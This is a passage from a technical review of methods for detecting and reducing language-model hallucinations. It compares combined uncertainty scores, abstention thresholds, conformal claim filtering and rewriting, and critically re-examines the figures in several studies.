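| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
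| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The best combination beats the best single score by 0.03 on average. For every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the best single score puts about 21 in the wrong order and the best combination about 18. The gains were 0.01 to 0.02 on code and 0.01 to 0.04 on the paragraphs of facts. Differences of 0.01 are hard to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the paper reports 0.828 for the best text-only score and 0.818 for the best score of any kind, but the second number could not be lower if both came from the same data.

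### Combinations that use only text

Text-only combinations average 0.03 below full ones. That gap is as large as the whole benefit of combining, so they roughly equal the best single score of any kind. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that they are nearly as effective as full combinations, and note that they beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 settings. Text-only combinations are useful for services that hide token probabilities, although the loss can be much larger than the average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, the text-only combination has an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the full one and 0.86 for P(True) alone.

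Combinations of token-probability scores from a single answer were less useful. They beat the best individual score in only 11 of 20 settings, with an average gain of less than 0.01. The six scores all summarise the same token probabilities, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many labels, and from where

Combinations began to beat single scores with as few as 100 labelled answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression at 200 to 300, although on some datasets it needed 400 to 500. Random forests needed 300 to 500 labels but sometimes performed better in the end. For the paragraphs of facts, few responses had to be labelled, but each response contained about 32 claims, so labelling 50 responses meant checking roughly 1,600 claims.

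The weighted average did badly on OpenR1-Math. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.90 for a random forest. It was even worse than P(True) alone, which it could have matched by giving P(True) all the weight. This is probably because the search covered too few of the possible weights. In steps of 0.1, three scores have 66 possible combinations of weights, but 19 scores have about 13 million, and the program tried only 1,000 settings. A tuned average is therefore safer with a few well-chosen scores.

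Bouchard and Chauhan found in 2025 that logistic regression did worse than most of the scores it combined. The 2026 study used cross-validation to choose a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, which may explain the difference, but the earlier paper gives too little detail to be sure.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another of the same type, such as two sets of mathematics problems. These combinations beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of combinations trained on the test dataset's own labels. The study did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another. Transfer between models looks risky, because token probabilities were informative for the GPT models on SimpleQA but nearly useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

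Training also makes the combined score easier to interpret. Cai and colleagues require CERET's weights to add to one so that the result resembles a probability, but a score of 0.68 still does not mean a 68% chance of being correct. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression. Most of this improvement comes from fitting to labels, so fitting a single score to labels would probably achieve much of it.

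### Agreement plus stated confidence

For models that write out long reasoning before they answer, the compute needed to generate samples may matter more than the effort of labeling. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a combination that needs no labels or token probabilities. It takes the most common answer to each question and averages, with equal weight, the share of samples that give that answer and the model's mean stated confidence in those samples.

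They tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 subjects, most of them multiple-choice. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Subjects | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 sets) | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science, engineering and economics (8 sets) | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
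| Humanities, law and business (6 sets) | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Psychology, one of those six | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

The combination with two samples therefore beat either score with eight, using about a quarter of the computation. This held in 14 of the 17 subjects. The exceptions were law, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In law, the combination had an AUROC of 0.654, compared with 0.668 for agreement with eight samples. The gaps on the other two were only 0.005, and AIME has just 60 problems. With eight samples each, the combination did better in all 17 subjects.

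Two samples are enough for a large gain because stated confidence can break the ties that agreement leaves. Agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, so most questions tie on agreement alone. If both samples answer Shovell with an average confidence of 85%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925. If they disagree and the chosen answer has the same confidence, the combined score is 0.675. Stated confidence would have to be 50 points higher to make up for the disagreement, and gaps that large are rare when most ratings are near the top of the range. This may be why Del and colleagues got almost the same AUROC with a wide range of weights.

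### When combining helps

Combining helps when the scores make different mistakes. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose two scores have the same AUROC, $A$, and each follows a bell curve of the same width for right and for wrong answers. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores among answers that are all right or all wrong. If $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, the average of the two scores has

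$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right).$$

Two scores with an AUROC of 0.75 reach 0.83 together if their correlation $\rho$ is 0, 0.78 if it is 0.5 and only 0.76 if it is 0.9. Del and colleagues similarly found that combining agreement with stated confidence helped most in mathematics and with few samples, where the two were least correlated.

The second score must also be reasonably good. Under the same model, averaging a score of 0.75 with an uncorrelated score of 0.60 gives 0.74, which is less than the better score alone. The best weights give 0.76. Labels are useful mainly for finding which scores to weight less.

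CERET's three scores seem limited in how much they can add to one another, because stability and entailment both measure agreement among the same five candidates, and cross-input uncertainty uses the same embeddings as stability. Adding P(True) or a check against a source document would bring in more independent evidence.

The number of labels is a good guide to which rule to use, if the labels come from the same model and a similar task. The thresholds below are approximate. They come from studies of flagging, and nobody has tested them for choosing between candidates.

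| Labelled answers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| None | Average the z-scores of two or three scores that use different evidence, or average agreement and stated confidence. |
| Fewer than 100 | Use the same average, and use the labels to remove any score that is close to guessing. |
| 100 to 300 | Use logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, or a tuned average of a few scores. |
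| More than 300 | Compare a random forest with logistic regression on labels that neither has seen, and keep the simpler method if the difference is small. |

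## Choosing, withholding or rewriting the answer

A score reduces hallucination only if a program acts on it. The program can choose the best candidate, withhold the answer, delete its weakest claims or have a model rewrite it. The table orders these actions by how much they change the output.

| Action | Extra cost beyond scoring | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a candidate | None | Every candidate is wrong, or a wrong one has the highest score. |
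| Withhold the answer | No computation, but the question goes unanswered | It withholds right answers and lets confident errors through. |
| Delete weak claims | One model call to split the answer and one to join what is left | It removes true details, and the remaining text may not answer the question. |
| Rewrite the text | One or more model calls, plus any search for evidence | The new text contains new errors. |

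### Choosing a candidate

CERET and other selection methods can't gain more than the oracle does. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of being right, five candidates would include at least one right answer 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. But candidates from the same model share many of their errors, which lowers the limit. In the probe tests described earlier, even 32 candidates from Qwen3-14B included no right answer for about 30% of the NQ-Open questions.

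Selection can also discard right answers. Suppose a model's most likely answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. If a selection rule corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers but replaces 5 of the right ones with wrong ones, the model is then right on 63. Reporting only the net gain of 3 leaves out the 5 new errors, which may matter to users who would have got the right answer without the rule.

Drawing candidates from more than one model can raise the limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) combine several versions of a model, with parameters drawn from a range of plausible values. They then pick the output that agrees best with the others, as in the minimum Bayes risk methods described earlier. They found that this reduced hallucinations, and that the improvement was closely related to how much the versions' predictions differed.

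Comparing the outputs can take a lot of computation. With $M$ versions and $N$ candidates each, comparing all candidates with one another takes $(MN)^2$ comparisons, while comparing them only within each version takes $MN^2$. For four versions with ten candidates each, the totals are 1,600 and 400.

### Withholding the answer

A program that withholds doubtful answers can avoid an error even when every candidate is wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. The program answers only if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know" or passes the question to a person. A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers given, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the program answers.

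Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Of the 40 answers with high scores, 37 are right, compared with 21 of the 30 with medium scores and 12 of the 30 with low scores.

| The program answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| High and medium scores | 70% | 17% | 12 |
| High scores only | 40% | 7.5% | 33 |

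The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worthwhile when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the program should answer whenever *p* is above 50%, which means giving the answers with high and medium scores. This earns 58 − 12 = 46 points, compared with 40 for answering everything. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the program should answer only when *p* is above 80%, which means giving only the answers with high scores. This earns 25 points, while answering everything loses 50.

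The rule needs a calibrated probability, but most scores are not calibrated. The usual solution is to pick the threshold by measuring coverage and error on labelled answers.

A threshold may achieve little when the score is weak. *HalluScan* sorted 600 answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, by how well five samples agreed. The error rate was 73% in the least consistent eighth of the answers, 36% in the most consistent eighth, and about 57% overall. A program that gave only the most consistent eighth would therefore lower the error rate from about 57% to 36%, but it would withhold seven answers in eight.

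No threshold on agreement can catch errors that a model repeats every time. In Ma and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, even a program that required complete agreement would have been wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions it answered. Daheim and colleagues report that disagreement among several versions of a model is useful for deciding when to abstain. Comparing versions might catch some errors that one version always repeats.

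A threshold that suits one kind of question can also fail on another. HalluScan's models were wrong on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions, but on only 2.5% from ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, they were wrong 74% of the time. HalluScan chose thresholds on one set and tested them on another, using F1 to measure how well they flagged wrong answers.

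| Questions used for the test | Threshold from TruthfulQA or Natural Questions | Threshold from ARC-Challenge | Flagging every answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Flagging every answer would have scored higher than the six detection methods did on average (0.82 and 0.85). These averages mostly reflect how often the models were wrong, and a user would need new labels to set a threshold for a new subject. The paper's figures also call for some caution, because the AUROC for its NLI check is 0.88 in the abstract but 0.58 in the results section.

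### Deleting weak claims

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes the rest. Claim filtering instead removes only the doubtful parts:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The program scores each claim, for example by claim-response entailment.
3. It drops every claim whose score is below a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

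Suppose an answer about Shovell contains ten claims. The seven true ones have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, and the three false ones have 0.75, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Claims kept | True claims kept | Accuracy | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 86% | 1 of 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 2 of 7 |

A threshold of 0.5 removes the three lowest-scoring claims, two false and one true. Removing the last false claim requires a threshold above 0.75, which also removes the true claim that scored 0.70. Filtering cannot correct a claim, so if the answer gives the wrong month for Shovell's death, the best result is an answer without a month.

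Bouchard and colleagues tested this procedure on the biographies and science answers described earlier. They call it uncertainty-aware decoding, a name Daheim and colleagues also use for their different method of choosing between candidates. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims in the biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also improved in the other nine combinations of model and dataset. Claim-response entailment generally gave the largest gains, closely followed by the graph method, and the question method gave the smallest.

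These percentages allow an estimate of what the filter removed. Of every 100 claims, 72 were true and 28 false. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true and 5 false, so it removed more true claims (about 27) than false ones (about 23). It removed about four-fifths of the false claims and more than a third of the true ones.

Much of that loss comes from cutting half the text when only 28% of it was false. Even with a perfect score, this cut would have removed 22 true claims. A lower threshold would keep more true claims but also more errors.

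The procedure takes little extra computation once the samples exist. With five samples, claim-response entailment and filtering require seven extra model outputs per answer: the five samples, one output to split the answer into claims and one to join the remaining claims. The splitting seems reliable. Two of the paper's authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand and found that one misstated the answer and 13 were unclear out of context. They also found three claims missing.

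Bouchard and colleagues also found that thresholds carry over well between biographies and science answers. They chose the thresholds by F1, which here combines the share of kept claims that are true with the share of true claims that are kept. With Llama 4 Maverick and claim-response entailment, a threshold tuned on the biographies scored 0.840 on the biographies, and one tuned on the science answers scored 0.812. But 68.6% of the model's biography claims were true, so keeping every claim would score about 0.814. By this measure, the threshold from the science answers was no better than not filtering. F1 is a poor guide for setting a filter because, when most claims are true, it gives a high score to a filter that removes almost nothing.

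Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer sounds more confident than the original even though some errors remain, and that readers can't see what the filter removed. Their toolkit therefore also returns the original answer and the score of every claim. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would avoid misleading readers in this way, but it would make the text more cluttered.

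### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

An accuracy of 90% per claim can still leave most answers with an error. If an answer keeps 12 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, all 12 are true only 28% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that the whole filtered answer is correct with a chosen probability. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any score into a guarantee by testing it on labelled examples:

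1. Collect *n* answers and label each of their claims as true or false.
2. Find each answer's safe threshold, the lowest one above which all the remaining claims are true. In the Shovell example, the highest-scoring false claim has 0.75, so the safe threshold is just above 0.75.
3. Sort the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at rank *r*, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

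$$r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

4. Use that threshold to filter new answers.

With 50 labelled answers and a target of 80%, *r* is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. The program therefore uses the 41st lowest safe threshold.

The guarantee follows from how the safe thresholds rank. If a new question comes from the same source as the *n* labelled ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that its safe threshold is no higher than the chosen threshold is *r*/(*n* + 1), or 41/51 = 80.4% in the example. When it is no higher, every claim left in the new answer is true.

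This argument holds for any score, even a random one. A poor score only makes the filter delete more claims, because some false claims then rank near the top and raise the threshold.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets, and they checked the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples contained it. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed around half of the claims. For Natural Questions, the share rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the filter removed only a tenth of the steps.

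The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled answers, so the share of correct answers can fall below the target with any one set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly divided their 50 answers into 25 for setting the threshold and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A user who aims for 80% with so few labels could easily end up with 70%.

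### When the filter deletes everything

An answer with no claims counts as correct because it contains no false claims. This convention can make a strict target look much more useful than it is.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested the method on answers that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini wrote after up to three rounds of document search. The questions came from three datasets, with 60 from each. With a target of 95%, the share of answers whose claims were all supported rose from 56–76% to 96–97%. But the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims, and only 10–51% of the answers had any claims left.

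In the case with the fewest surviving answers, 9.7% of all answers were non-empty. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed, and only non-empty answers can fail, so only about 57–71% of the answers a user would see were fully supported. That is in the same range as the unfiltered answers, so the headline figure of at least 96% comes almost entirely from blank answers. In the case with the most surviving answers, the same calculation gives 92–95%, which is a real improvement.

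The small number of labels helps explain why the filter was so severe. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers to set each threshold. With a target of 95%, *r* is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the program took the highest of the 30 safe thresholds. A single answer with a high-scoring false claim could therefore decide the threshold for every new question.

The score multiplies the question's embedding similarity to a document by the claim's similarity to the same document. Embeddings are weak at catching wrong dates and numbers, so the score is too. The labels are also uncertain, because the same model wrote the answers and judged whether their claims had support.

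Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that strict targets lead to empty answers, in tests on biographies, mathematics and search questions. They recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty, and the share of those that are correct. They also measure whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 adds *i*⁵, *i*⁻²⁵ and *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1. It wrongly takes *i*⁻²⁵ to be *i* instead of −*i*, so it gets 3*i* instead of *i*. If a filter deletes the wrong step and the wrong total, the two remaining steps are true but don't answer the question.

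Deleting steps from an argument can also leave later steps unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

More basically, the labelled questions must resemble the ones users ask. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did not hold when the data changed or when they added distractors (deliberately misleading inputs). For example, a threshold set on biographies of famous people may be too low for obscure ones.

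Better scores would help at any target and need not require much computation. In the same study, small NLI models that checked claims against a reference text matched or outperformed language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Rewriting the text

Of the four actions, only rewriting can replace a false claim with a true one that no candidate contained. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), the information for the correction comes from the model itself. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, and can repeat the last two steps. Each round of criticism and revision takes two more model calls.

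Reflection can catch slips, such as a miscopied number, but HalluScan points out that it is unlikely to help a model that lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell after they tried. A rewrite can therefore add errors as well as remove them. The models in that study are now old, so its results may understate what current models can do.

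Whether rewriting helps overall depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let *a* be the original accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The new accuracy is

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)f,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{b}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If 70% of the original answers are correct, rewriting raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. The required ratio rises with the original accuracy, reaching nine at 90%.

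Scores can help limit rewriting to the answers that need it. If rewriting fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, rewriting all 100 answers from the withholding example fixes 6 and breaks 7, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. Rewriting only the 30 answers with low scores fixes 3.6 on average and breaks 1.2, so accuracy rises to 72.4%. It also takes less than a third of the computation. The gain depends on how well the score identifies wrong answers, and errors that the model repeats confidently would again be missed.

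Chain-of-Verification, which HalluScan also describes, applies the same idea to single claims. A model writes questions that test the claims in its draft, answers them, and uses the answers to correct the draft. The questions focus the check on particular facts, but without a search the answers still come from the same model.

Retrieved evidence adds information that the model may not have. Chen and colleagues found that models consistently wrote better answers when given a reference text, with large gains on biographies and search questions. With a reference, the small open model Qwen3 4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of lesser-known people. The models were writing new answers rather than correcting old ones, but the results suggest that giving a model a relevant document would improve a doubtful answer more than asking it to try again.

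The references in that study were chosen to contain the answer, but a real search may not find such references. Models can also make unsupported claims when they are given evidence. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, the models were given retrieved documents, but between 24% and 44% of their answers contained at least one unsupported claim before filtering.

A direct comparison of self-correction, score-guided rewriting and rewriting from evidence would be more useful than these separate results. HalluScan does not provide one because its results cover only detection, although its full title mentions mitigating hallucinations.

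Claim filtering ends with a model joining the remaining claims into a text, and even this light rewriting can introduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the final text assumes that the model neither adds nor removes claims. They labelled the claims before filtering, and Bouchard and colleagues calculated accuracy from grades for individual claims, so neither set of figures includes mistakes made in joining.

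One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows how filtering can make a text misleading even if each remaining sentence is true. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and added a note that more information was needed to tell which one the user meant. The filtered version describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. The filter removed doubtful claims about the other three, but it also removed the warning that the name was ambiguous.

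A program can guard against added claims by splitting the rewritten text into claims again and using an NLI model to check that the approved claims entail each one. If any claim fails, the program can show the approved claims as a list instead. This check looks only for additions, so it would not restore the warning about John Estes. Comparing the rewritten text with the original answer as well might detect omissions.

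## Which scores help on question answering, and which errors they miss

Choosing a candidate is the simplest of these actions and the only one Cai and colleagues tested. For question answering, they used two models from 2023, the 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna v1.3 and Llama 2 chat. Both answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory. The table gives hit rates in percent. The last row is CERET's gain divided by the oracle's.

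| Selection rule | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, Natural Questions | Llama 2, TriviaQA | Llama 2, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 57.8 | 18.6 | 51.0 | 15.3 |
| The model picks a candidate | 60.0 | 19.4 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| Majority vote | 59.7 | 20.0 | 51.6 | 15.7 |
| CERET | 62.0 | 21.2 | 55.1 | 17.2 |
| Oracle | 70.0 | 27.7 | 66.7 | 24.5 |
| Share of the possible gain | 34% | 29% | 26% | 21% |

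CERET came first in all four tests. Majority voting achieved about 15% of the possible gain with Vicuna and 4% with Llama 2. The 3.5% advantage reported in the paper's abstract is the largest of CERET's four margins over voting. The others are 2.3, 1.5 and 1.2 points, and each comes from a single run.

With Vicuna on Natural Questions, CERET missed 79% of the questions. It could not have avoided most of these errors, because for 72% of all questions, none of the five candidates matched the correct answer.

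### Stability alone matches the combination

Cai and colleagues also ran Vicuna with one score at a time.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 57.82 | 18.61 |
| Entailment only | 57.66 | 18.51 |
| Cross-input uncertainty only | 59.90 | 19.46 |
| Stability only | 61.96 | 21.19 |
| All three, with tuned weights | 61.96 | 21.19 |

Stability alone gives exactly the same result as the three scores combined on both sets of questions. The search for weights included zero, so the simplest explanation is that tuning on the labelled questions gave stability all the weight and dropped the other two scores. Cai and colleagues describe synergies between the three scores, but these results show no sign of any.

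Refining with the entailment score did slightly worse than no refinement. This may be because, as described earlier, a bare name entails nothing and the score favours extra detail, which exact matching counts as an error. For example, "Dotheboys Hall in Yorkshire" entails the correct answer, "Dotheboys Hall", but would score zero under exact matching.

Stability beat the majority vote by 2.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions, even though both methods reward agreement. Stability probably did better because embeddings can match similar answers that are worded differently, such as "Dotheboys" and "Dotheboys Hall".

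### Blends of the three scores

A second experiment makes the case for combining the scores look even weaker. Cai and colleagues varied one score's weight between 0.2 and 0.8 and split the rest equally between the other two. The hit rate varied by no more than 0.4 points, which they present as evidence that the method is robust.

However, the plot's vertical axis runs from about 57.3 to 57.8 for TriviaQA and from about 17.4 to 17.9 for Natural Questions. Going by the table above, these blends would do no better than unrefined outputs on TriviaQA and worse on Natural Questions. Even a blend with 80% of the weight on stability would score about four points lower on TriviaQA than stability alone.

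This comparison is uncertain because the figure isn't labelled with the model or the half of the data used. The model is probably Vicuna, because the figure's ROUGE-1 scores for DialogSum are close to 34, like Vicuna's elsewhere in the paper, while Llama 2's are below 31. But the questions may come from the half used for tuning, where the result without refinement could be different. A baseline one point lower would be enough to explain the apparent loss on Natural Questions, but not the four-point gap on TriviaQA.

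Another possible cause is the scaling of the scores, which could make entailment determine most choices even with a small weight. The TriviaQA blends score about the same as entailment alone, but the Natural Questions blends score below it, so scaling can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who skips the tuning on short answers may get no benefit.

### A baseline of 74.2 on 100 questions

A preprint version of the paper includes a small test with Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic. The published version drops the test, although one sentence still refers to its result. Cai and colleagues used 100 TriviaQA questions and report these hit rates:

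| No refinement | Entailment only | Stability only | Cross-input uncertainty only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

This time, the uncertainty score alone did as well as the combination. Cai and colleagues conclude that different scores suit different models, but uncertainty beat stability by only one question.

The baseline score of 74.2 can't come from one answer to each of 100 questions, because each answer scores 0 or 1 and the result would be a whole number, as it is in the other four columns. It could be an average over all five candidates, since 371 correct answers out of 500 is exactly 74.2%. The paper's wording also suggests this, because it describes the "sampled predictions", in the plural, as the baseline without refinement. Other explanations are possible, such as three questions missing from the baseline alone, since 72 correct answers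 out of 97 also rounds to 74.2%. The instructions published with the code cover only summarisation, so they don't show how this baseline was calculated.

If the baseline is an average over candidates, it measures the expected score from picking one of the five at random. In the admiral example, three of the five candidates are correct, so the baseline would score 0.6 on that question and CERET would score 1. CERET would show a gain of 0.4 even if the model's first choice had been Shovell.

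A user who asks once usually gets the model's most likely answer or something close to it, which tends to be better than a random candidate from a varied list. CERET's benefit to that user would then be smaller than the 1.9 to 4.2 points in the main results, and could be close to zero. This would agree with Tomov and colleagues' finding that voting gave almost the same accuracy as always taking the most likely token. It would also mean that entailment alone chooses about as well as chance. CERET's margins over majority voting would not change, because both methods choose from the same candidates.

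### Four kinds of wrong answer

CERET's results show how often selection works but not which errors it misses. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the model's samples agree and whether the model gives its answer high token-level confidence. The initials of the four resulting types form the paper's title. The examples in the table apply these types to the admiral question.

| Type | Samples | Token confidence | Example | Scores that can detect it |
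|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | Russell, then Boyle, then Benbow, each with high confidence | Agreement, judge model |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Russell every time, with high confidence | Independent judge model |
| Confabulation | Differ | Low | A different name each time, with low confidence | All three |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Russell every time, with low confidence | Token probabilities, judge model |

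Drift is possible even though the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than one, because many scores average over tokens, and the easy tokens can hide doubt about the name. "Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in Farquhar and colleagues' work, where it covers any wrong answer that varies arbitrarily.

This scheme is partly circular. It uses the agreement score to identify errors on which the samples agree, so that score must miss those errors. Chauhan acknowledges this and treats the judge models as the more independent test.

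The study covers 500 questions from each of four sets, answered by three models. It compares six agreement scores, five scores based on token probabilities and four judge models. The PopQA questions are about people and things of varying fame, the HaluEval questions are designed to provoke hallucination, and the SelfAware questions have no known answer. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind. Chauhan chose the best scores using the test results, so the figures are slightly inflated.

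| Questions | Model | Agreement | Token probabilities | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
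| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On TriviaQA, all three kinds of score work well for Llama-3-8B and much less well for the two stronger models. Chauhan attributes this to stronger models making fewer uncertain errors, so that a larger share of their errors is entrenched. This is plausible, but on PopQA agreement works better for GPT-4o and Gemini than for Llama.

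Grading mistakes could also explain part of the drop on TriviaQA. The grader looks for a reference answer inside the response, so it can reject a correct answer that uses another name. Suppose it wrongly rejects 25 answers from each model, and a score's true AUROC is 0.85. The measured AUROC would be 0.81 for Llama, which has 205 recorded errors, and 0.76 for GPT-4o, which has 98. This gap is about a third of the difference in the table.

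The counts of the four types are also hard to interpret because Chauhan includes correct answers in them. In PopQA, 87% of Llama's answers about famous subjects fall in the entrenched group, but many of these may be correct answers that the model knows well. HaluEval gives firmer evidence of entrenched errors. GPT-4o has 64.6% of its answers in the entrenched group, but only 29.8% of its answers are correct. Even if every correct answer were in that group, about half of the model's errors would still have to be there.

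### If three samples name Russell

The admiral example shows what happens to CERET when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose Russell appears three times, and Shovell and Boyle once each. The invented scores from earlier sections then change places, except for cross-input uncertainty, which depends on answers to other questions. With equal weights and a scale of 1, the scores after the sigmoid are:

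| Candidate | Stability | Entailment | Cross-input uncertainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell (3 copies) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Shovell (1 copy) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Russell wins. Shovell scores better only on cross-input uncertainty, which would need more than half the total weight to change the result. A majority vote would also select Russell.

In this case, two of the five samples disagree, which gives some warning, and a program designed to be cautious could withhold the answer. If all five samples named Russell, there would be no disagreement to signal a possible error.

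### Scores on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how much harder it is to detect self-consistent errors, which every sample repeats, than errors that vary between samples. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. One test set combined correct answers with self-consistent errors, and the other combined correct answers with errors that varied. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models and question sets.

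| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy is nearly the best score for errors that vary, but the worst for self-consistent errors. The second result follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the score tends to rank the errors as safer. The other three scores also get worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

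Tan and colleagues compared nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a growing share of the total. All the models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

### How common they are

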